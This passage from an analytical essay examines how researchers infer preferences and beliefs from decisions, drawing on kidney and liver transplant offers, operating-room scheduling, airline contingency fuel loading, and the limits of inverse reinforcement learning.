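The estimates are medically plausible. One offer from a donor aged 18 to 34 is worth as much to a typical 40-year-old as a 1.77 per cent increase in the supply of donors, while an offer from a donor over 49 is worth only as much as a 0.14 per cent increase. For a 70-year-old the figures are 5.37 and 1.91 per cent, so the donor's age makes much less difference proportionally.

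The model is less impressive at predicting individual decisions. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2021), in *Supplement to “Equilibrium Allocations Under Alternative Waitlist Designs”*, tested it on offers from the first half of 2014. Its squared error was 86 per cent of the error from assuming the same chance of acceptance for every offer. A version with many more terms fitted the original data better but did worse than that assumption on the new offers.

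### Patients with poorer prospects

The best evidence that patients look ahead comes from people whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. They can expect fewer offers, so they should be less selective about the ones they get. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, in *Dynamic Incentives in Waitlist Mechanisms*, tested this on 17 million offers to 105,536 patients across much of the United States. They measured each patient's sensitivity by the percentage of donors who would be incompatible.

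More sensitive patients did accept offers more readily. With few controls, moving from one end of the scale to the other was associated with a rise of 1.41 percentage points in the chance of accepting an offer. With controls for priority, health, the donor and match quality, the rise was 0.23 points, still more than the average acceptance rate of about 0.18 per cent. In the New York records, the rise with full controls was 0.77 points.

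The drop from 1.41 to 0.23 shows that other differences between patients account for most of the raw pattern, and unrecorded differences could account for some of what remains. However, the most obvious unrecorded difference is that sensitive patients tend to be less healthy and to gain less from a transplant, which should weaken the pattern by making them decline more often.

### How much the rules identify

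Two patients can be offered the same kidney on the same day but have very different prospects if they decline it. Few of the other cases allow this comparison.

The comparison is still confounded, because the characteristics that determine a patient's priority can also affect how much they would gain from the kidney. According to *Dynamic Incentives*, there is no known variation in priority that leaves the patient's characteristics unchanged. An analyst who lets K vary freely with those characteristics can set V to zero and fit the same refusals, much as Rust's flexible cost curve could fit a manager who ignored the future. Written rules give the analyst a well-founded value for V, but the analyst still has to assume that patients use it.

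General results on stopping problems support this conclusion. *DO-IQS* (2025) notes that the situations in which an expert stops are unique, but more than one set of rewards can explain them. A theorem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that the analyst sees an agent stop in at least two environments with different costs, and even then it yields only a set of possible costs.

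A change in the list's priority rules allows a more direct test. The new rules took effect on 4 December 2014 and changed many patients' prospects overnight without changing their health. An analyst could check whether the same patients then became more or less selective about similar kidneys. Agarwal and colleagues ended their data in 2013 to avoid modelling how patients adjusted to the reform.

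### Changing the rules

Agarwal and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the long-run effects of different rules. In these forecasts, patients adjust their thresholds until their expectations match the offers they get. The table compares each rule with the one in force before the reform. The second column gives the average effect on patients as an equivalent change in the supply of donors, and the last column shows the forecast if patients kept accepting at their old rates.

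| Rule | Benefit to patients | Kidneys discarded | Discarded, with acceptance fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules adopted in 2014 | −0.8% | −0.5% | 0.0% |
| First come, first served | +1.5% | +2.1% | +0.1% |
| Last come, first served | −50.6% | −24.8% | −2.7% |
| Highest predicted benefit first | +3.8% | −0.2% | −1.0% |
| Priorities designed from the estimates | +18.2% | −7.2% | – |

Under last come, first served, newcomers push a patient down the list, so anyone who declines a kidney today can expect worse offers later. Patients therefore become less selective, and fewer kidneys are discarded, but patients accept kidneys that suit them badly. A forecast that assumes patients' acceptance behavior stays fixed misses about nine-tenths of the fall in discards. The official simulator that informed the 2014 reform made this assumption.

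Nobody has run the New York list this way, so the error is a gap between two forecasts, and its exact size depends on the model. When Agarwal and colleagues varied their assumptions about hidden differences between patients, discounting, sample size and the limit on offers, the fall in discards ranged from 18.6 to 22.6 per cent and the loss to patients from 28 to 59 per cent. The designed priorities would also leave nearly a third of patient types more than 5 per cent worse off. A more cautious design would leave only about 2 per cent of types that much worse off, and would bring an average gain of 12.2 per cent.

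Newer simulators also learn to predict acceptance from past decisions. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) predicts it from 100 characteristics of the donor and the patient. *The ETKidney simulator* (2025), built for the Eurotransplant network, first predicts whether a hospital would accept the kidney for any of its patients, and then whether it would accept it for a particular patient. Such models can predict well under the present rules, but their predictions may no longer hold if a reform changes what patients can expect from waiting.

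Ignoring the future can also distort the inferred preferences. *Inverse Online Learning* (2022) studies how the considerations behind liver decisions changed over the years. It compares its method with a form of inverse reinforcement learning that treats each offer as a separate decision. With such a method, a surgeon who declines a good liver in the hope of an excellent one will seem to think poorly of the good one.

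### A taste for waiting

Agarwal and colleagues' model includes no intrinsic taste for open options, and it would hide one because it measures value relative to declining every offer. Suppose the first patient in the threshold example gets a private bonus, worth 0.6 years of life, for each year they remain uncommitted. If they declined every offer, they would collect a bonus worth 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 years on average. Relative to that, the three kidneys are worth 7, 3 and −1, and waiting is worth 3.1. The patient therefore declines the middle kidney, as would someone who had no such taste and would gain 7, 3 and −1 years from the kidneys. The analyst would underestimate how much the patient values the kidneys.

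This mistake would not make forecasts for new list rules wrong if the bonus stayed the same. But if the patient enjoyed having many likely offers, new rules would change the bonus and the forecasts would be wrong. The evidence from sensitive patients doesn't rule out a taste for having many likely offers, because a patient with few prospects would lose less of the bonus by accepting.

Removing offers that patients always decline could show whether they value the number of options as well as the chance of a good one. In the example, the first patient's threshold stays at 5.1 even if all the kidneys worth 2 disappear, since the patient would have declined them anyway. If real patients became less selective after a rule change removed only kidneys they always refused, that would suggest they do value the number of options, although they might instead have misunderstood the change.

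### Mistaken expectations

The model also assumes that patients know their average chances of future offers. Suppose a patient has the prospects in the first row of the threshold table but believes they have those in the second. They will decline a kidney worth 6, and an analyst who assumes their expectations are correct will infer that the kidney was worth less than 5.1 to them. Agarwal and colleagues found that a patient's recent offers did not predict their decisions. This fits the assumption that patients rely on long-run averages, but doesn't establish that their beliefs about those averages are accurate.

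Liver offers give some reason for doubt. In *Decision Support for Organ Offers in Liver Transplantation*, Volk, Goodrich and colleagues (2015) predicted how much life each patient would gain over the next five years by accepting an offer instead of waiting, allowing for the chance of a later transplant. Even when the predicted gain was more than a year, patients and their surgeons declined 90 per cent of the time. When accepting had any predicted benefit, 80 per cent of patients who accepted were alive three years later, compared with 66 per cent of those who declined.

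Some of those who declined may have been too frail for surgery in ways the database missed. Volk and colleagues doubt that this explains all the declined offers, because in their experience fewer than one in five patients on the list are that frail. The livers were also usable, since each eventually went to someone. However, the survival predictions were only modestly accurate, and a surgeon may decline a liver for one patient to accept it for another.

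Kidney patients' choices seem to contain information about survival. Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2025), in *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, estimated that transplants under the actual system added 9.29 years of life on average. Following the same priorities without letting patients refuse would have added 8.05 years, and assigning kidneys at random would have added 7.54. To correct for patients choosing their kidneys, the researchers used differences in organ scarcity, which affect willingness to accept a kidney but should not affect how well it works. Their estimates don't separate the value of a kidney from the value of waiting. They say that doing so would require a model of beliefs about future offers.

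Data on outcomes can help separate beliefs from preferences. *Improving Organ Procurement Operations* (Adam, Agarwal and Ghassemi, 2026) studies an earlier decision, whether to ask a dying patient's family about donation. The organisations responsible recovered organs from only 39 per cent of the potential donors whose organs surgeons could have transplanted. Adam and colleagues attribute 12 per cent of the missed donors to mistaken beliefs, 16 per cent to overly cautious preferences and the rest to families who declined. This division assumes that each organisation had the same preferences for every donor, judged families' willingness correctly, and was right about two overall transplant rates. A similar study of kidney offers would need its own assumptions about what patients believe.

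### Other reasons to refuse

Surgeons may also have an incentive to reject organs that would lower their hospital's survival rate, as the economist David Howard suggested in a 2002 paper. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary, *Transplant surgeons sometimes reject a poor quality liver*, Howard found that the first surgeon to receive an offer rejected 45 per cent of livers. Among patients who received a transplant, 38 per cent of the least sick got a low-quality liver, compared with 43 per cent of sicker patients. The difference fits the idea that surgeons hold out for a better liver when a patient is well enough to wait.

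A surgeon with that motive would refuse a risky organ even if no better one were likely to come. The motive can't easily explain why sensitive patients accept more kidneys, since their poorer health should make a surgeon more careful. *Behavioral Reference Points in Organ Utilization* (Schnier, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2013) looked at what happened when hospitals fell short of the survival standards set by Medicare's regulator. Acceptance of kidneys fell in two regions but rose in five, so hospitals didn't consistently become more cautious.

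Schnier and colleagues also asked whether surgeons judge kidneys against a reference point, the median kidney. In five regions, a kidney below the median needed a larger improvement in quality to be accepted than one above it. The researchers interpret this as loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. An ordinary acceptance threshold could produce the same pattern, because surgeons would still refuse a slightly better kidney if it were far below the threshold.

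Patients may also learn from one another's refusals. The thirtieth patient in line knows that the patients ahead have turned the kidney down, and may conclude that something is wrong with it. In *The Sound of Silence*, Zhang (2009) studied 9,384 decisions in Texas, including 58 pairs of kidneys from the same donor. On average, the 30th patient in line accepted the first kidney of a pair and the 45th accepted the second. Zhang presents this gap as early evidence of learning, but some gap is inevitable because the pairs were sorted by which kidney was accepted first. The stronger evidence is that a model with learning fitted the decisions better than one in which all patients knew something about the kidney that was missing from the database.

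Agarwal and colleagues prefer the explanation that Zhang rejected. They include a hidden quality for each donor, and use how soon a donor's second kidney is accepted after the first to estimate how much that quality varies. They also point out that Zhang's data come from 2002, when patients received less detailed information about donors and had more reason to rely on others' refusals.

A more recent study, *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (Doval, Echenique and colleagues, 2024), found that patients further down the line for a lung were less likely to give final acceptance, even after controlling for the recorded characteristics of patient and donor. In the study's simulations, hiding patients' positions led to more transplants but lower average benefit, because early refusals also warn people about bad lungs. Medical researchers have called for a trial that hides positions from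 some transplant centres. Such a trial could help separate learning from waiting, because at first it would change what patients know about others' refusals without changing their later offers.

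## Reserve fuel and operating-room time: margins with a price

Some operators set their safety margins in minutes, and analysts can partly observe what those margins cost. Airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, decide how much fuel to load beyond the expected need. Hospitals decide how long to reserve an operating room for each patient. The records also show how much fuel each flight used or how long each operation took, so analysts can check how often the margin was large enough.

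### The newsvendor rule

A newsvendor has to buy papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Let D be the amount that turns out to be needed and Q the amount reserved. Each unit short costs S, and each unit left over costs E. One more unit in reserve saves S if it is needed and wastes E if it isn't, so the operator should keep adding units until the two balance on average. At that point

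S / E = P(D ≤ Q) / P(D > Q).

A reserve that is enough half the time implies a cost ratio of 1, and one that is enough 99.5 per cent of the time implies 0.995 / 0.005 = 199. The analyst assumes that the operator chose well and infers the costs from that choice, as with Zurcher's engine records.

### Operations that overran

*Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) applied the rule to 258 heart operations at one hospital. The operations took 367 minutes on average, but the hospital had reserved only 338. Overall, 63 per cent of operations overran, including about 75 per cent of those with several procedures and about 60 per cent of the rest. The reserved time was therefore long enough for 37 per cent of operations, so the hospital behaved as if a minute of overrun cost 0.37 / 0.63 = 0.59 times as much as a minute of idle time.

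This calculation treats all operations alike. Olivares and colleagues also predicted a range of durations for each operation from the patient, the procedure and the surgeon, then worked out which cost ratio would justify the time reserved. Two versions of their model gave median ratios of 0.56 and 0.64. (They report the inverse, the cost of idle time divided by the cost of overruns.)

Overtime costs more than regular hours, so one would expect hospitals to reserve more time than this. Olivares and colleagues cite research at two university hospitals which estimated that overruns cost 75 per cent more than idle time. By the newsvendor rule, a hospital with those costs should reserve enough time for 64 per cent of operations to finish within it.

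The hospital may instead have disliked overruns but expected operations to be shorter than they were. Surgeons may be overconfident, or may understate a case's length to get it onto the schedule. The room was available for 11.5 hours a day. Two average reservations would fit into that with 14 minutes to spare, but two average operations would run 43 minutes over.

Olivares and colleagues show that their data can't separate the two explanations. If they assume that forecasts were 20 per cent too short, as earlier research suggested, the average cost ratio rises to about 2. If they fix the ratio at 1.75, the forecasts come out about 15 per cent too short. They have some evidence of understatement. Emergencies overran 54 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for other cases, and surgeons have less reason to understate how long an emergency will take, since its urgency gets it onto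 the schedule anyway. But emergencies use staff and rooms set aside for them, which may make idle time less costly, so the hospital may have reserved more time for them.

### Fuel that flights carry and don't burn

American rules require a domestic flight to carry enough fuel to reach its destination and then fly for another 45 minutes. If the forecast is poor, it must also carry enough to reach an alternate airport. Dispatchers can add more. At some airlines, software suggests an extra amount that would have kept 99 per cent of similar flights in the past year from using any of the 45-minute reserve.

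The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?* summarises a study by Ryerson, Hansen and two colleagues of about 570,000 flights by one large American airline in the year to May 2013. Three-quarters of the flights carried at least 13 minutes of contingency fuel beyond the suggested amount, and virtually all landed with the 45-minute reserve untouched. The surplus is expensive because most aircraft burn about one pound of fuel to carry ten pounds 2,000 miles. Carrying this surplus and fuel for alternate airports the rules didn't require accounted for 1.04 per cent of the fuel burned on a typical flight and cost the airline $51.7 million a year. Carrying all the fuel flights landed with, including the required reserve, cost $223 million.

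The airline operates about 720,000 flights a year, so the surplus costs about $72 a flight. A flight that runs low normally diverts to another airport, which costs about $25,000. The surplus would pay for itself if it prevented one diversion in every 350 flights. With only the suggested amount, about one flight in 100 would start to use its reserve, so nearly three in ten of those flights would have to divert for the surplus to be worth its cost. That seems a lot for aircraft with up to 45 minutes of fuel left, unless the airline treats the reserve as untouchable. But the $25,000 covers only direct operating costs, and a dispatcher may also worry about safety or blame.

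Kang (2017), in *Changing Fuel Loading Behavior to Improve Airline Fuel Efficiency*, used the newsvendor rule to estimate how much dispatchers at a large American airline worried about running short. Their extra fuel was enough on 99.96 per cent of flights, which by the simple rule implies a ratio of shortage cost to excess cost of about 2,500. Kang then estimated a distribution of fuel needs for each flight from its distance, airports, month and weather forecast, and fitted a shortage cost to each of 96 dispatchers. The average ratio was about 1,200. On a 2,000-mile flight, a dispatcher with that ratio would consider using one minute of the reserve as bad as burning two hours' worth of fuel.

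Dispatchers differed widely, and Kang used a survey to look for reasons. In two versions of the model, those who scored one standard deviation higher on attention to detail had ratios 22 to 24 per cent lower. Dispatchers who cared about conserving resources also had lower ratios, and those aged 46 to 55 had higher ones than those aged 35 or under, but each of these results was significant in only one version. Answers to questions about risk, mostly financial risk, did not significantly predict the ratio. With fewer than 100 dispatchers, the study could easily have missed an effect, but the result does not support the idea that the ratio measures a general dislike of risk. Kang suggests that detail-oriented dispatchers evaluate the available information more carefully. If so, their ratios may be lower because of what they know rather than because they mind running short less.

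### Caution or mistaken belief

Kang assumes that dispatchers know the true distribution of fuel needs, and acknowledges that their beliefs are hard to estimate without strong assumptions. The estimated cost ratio depends heavily on this assumption. If fuel needs follow a normal distribution, a reserve that is enough 99.5 per cent of the time is 2.58 standard deviations above the average need. A dispatcher who believes the standard deviation is twice its true value will place the same reserve only 1.29 standard deviations above average, and expect it to be enough 90 per cent of the time. The reserve then implies a cost ratio of about 9 instead of 199. The same mistaken belief would reduce a ratio of 1,200 to about 16.

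Dispatchers may well expect more variation than the software predicts. Kang reports that they rarely trust its suggestions, which are based on a normal curve fitted to a year of flights in all weathers. A dispatcher who sees storms in the forecast may be right to expect a wider spread that day. As with drivers' following gaps, we can't tell from the size of the margin whether the dispatcher expects more variation or is more cautious.

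An intrinsic taste for spare fuel would also raise the ratio. Suppose a shortage costs 100 times as much per minute as carrying unused fuel, but the dispatcher values leftover fuel for its own sake at half the cost of carrying it. The dispatcher will load as much fuel as someone with no such taste and a ratio of 200.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases and false beliefs. An analyst who sees only behaviour can choose any reward and find a planner that makes it fit. For example, the dispatcher might load fuel by rote and want nothing, or might want flights to run short of fuel but always do the opposite of what would achieve this. Demonstrations in more environments need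 not help. The two-environment method that Villin and colleagues build on avoids the problem only by assuming that the analyst knows how the expert plans.

Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to rule out such absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are close to the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner, for instance, adds almost nothing to the program. They also argue, but only informally, that the explanation people would accept is more complex.

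They conclude that analysts can't rely on behaviour alone and also need normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as reasonable planning. These assumptions can be modest. They cite Evans and colleagues, who infer preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. For a dispatcher, it might be enough to assume that people can say roughly how often they expect to run short.

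### Asking, informing and changing the price

Suppose the true standard deviation of fuel need is 10 minutes. One dispatcher has correct beliefs and a cost ratio of 199. Another thinks the standard deviation is 20 minutes and has a cost ratio of about 9. Both load 25.8 minutes of fuel above the average need. The table shows what each would load if conditions changed.

| Change | Correct belief, ratio 199 | Spread believed doubled, ratio 9 |
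|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 min | 25.8 min |
| True spread halves, and the second dispatcher still doubles it | 12.9 min | 12.9 min |
| Both see and accept an accurate record of past flights | 25.8 min | 12.9 min |
| Carrying fuel becomes twice as expensive | 23.3 min | 18.3 min |

The most direct remedy is to ask dispatchers how often they expect to run short. The first would expect to on one flight in 200, and the second on one in ten. *Uncertainties that flight crews and dispatchers must consider when calculating the fuel* (Trujillo, 1996) lists the uncertainties that lead people to add fuel, but an analyst would also need the probabilities people attach to them. It would be best to collect these before the dispatcher chooses the fuel load, so that they don't just justify the choice.

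How margins vary with uncertainty is less informative, as the second row shows. Hao, Hansen and Ryerson (2016), in *Fueling for contingencies*, found that each extra minute in the standard deviation of flight time was associated with 0.88 minutes more contingency fuel, or 1.66 minutes if fuel for alternates is included. This is consistent with the margin being at least partly a response to risk, but a dispatcher who always doubles the spread would respond in the same way as a more cautious one. The response is also surprisingly small. With a ratio of 1,200 and correct beliefs, each minute of standard deviation should add about 3.1 minutes of fuel. Part of the margin may therefore be a fixed habit, although the variation researchers measure in past flights may also differ from the uncertainty dispatchers face on the day.

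Differences in how predictable operations are can be more useful when the suspected mistake is in the average. A margin based on costs should grow with the uncertainty, whereas a surgeon who underestimates every operation by the same proportion will do so however predictable its length is. Olivares and colleagues point out that this could distinguish the two explanations, but they found no significant differences in uncertainty among their operations.

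Better information distinguishes the two dispatchers only if they believe it. Kang estimated from past flights that improved fuel predictions could save the airline $61.5 million a year with no loss of safety, but did not give the predictions to dispatchers. Dispatchers who received them and changed nothing might be very cautious, or might distrust the new figures too. Predictions that come with reasons might be easier to trust. *Contingency Fuel Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning for Airline Operations* (Lothaller, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between TU Delft and the airline KLM, takes this approach.

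A field experiment with airline captains shows how other influences can complicate such a test. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020) found that monitoring and targets in particular led captains to save fuel. An earlier account, *A New Approach to an Age-Old Problem*, covers more than 40,000 Virgin Atlantic flights and reports improvements before, during and after each one. Captains who learn how much fuel they use also learn that someone is watching, so a change in behaviour needn't mean that their beliefs had been mistaken.

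An analyst can learn from changes in the price of fuel without giving anyone new information. In the last row of the table, the second dispatcher cuts the margin by more because halving a ratio of about 9 lowers the best reserve by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for a ratio of 199, and because this dispatcher believes that a standard deviation is 20 minutes instead of 10. An analyst who knew the shape of the distribution could use the difference to estimate both the ratio and the believed spread. But this only works if the normal curve is accurate far from the average and dispatchers take the price into account.

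### Buffers and options

The newsvendor makes one decision before knowing how much will be needed, so the rule values a buffer, which absorbs a shock without changing the plan. Extra fuel can also provide an option, because it lets the crew change the plan later, such as by diverting.

Suppose two flights each reach their destination with 30 spare minutes of fuel. The first is 30 minutes from an open alternate, and the second is 90 minutes from its nearest one. Both can circle through a 20-minute congestion delay and then land, but if the airport closes for three hours, only the first can divert without using its reserve. The rule treats the two margins as equal. It also makes the cost of a shortage proportional to the number of minutes, although a diversion costs about the same whether the flight would have been one minute short or ten.

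The same fuel can't serve both purposes in full. After circling for 20 minutes, the first flight has only 10 spare minutes left and can no longer reach its alternate without using the reserve. The crew therefore has to decide when to stop waiting, much as a patient does with kidney offers. On the Antarctic flight, the crew had already lost the option of returning to Christchurch, so the fuel that let them hold for nearly two hours after the first approach was only a buffer.

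Hospitals can also replace part of a staffing buffer with a later decision. *The Timing of Staffing Decisions in Hospital Operating Rooms* uses the newsvendor model to compare setting nurse staffing with no information about the day's workload to setting it once the number of cases is known. A hospital that can wait for the case count can match its staff to the work and keep fewer spare nurses each day.

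Fuel records can make it hard to tell whether a dispatcher wanted the option to divert or only time to circle. As Kang notes, dispatchers sometimes name an alternate that the rules don't require just to get more fuel on board. The choice of airport may show which they wanted, because only a dispatcher who wants the option to divert has reason to care whether the alternate stays open when the destination closes. That dispatcher should choose an airport that is likely to stay open over a nearer one under the same storm.
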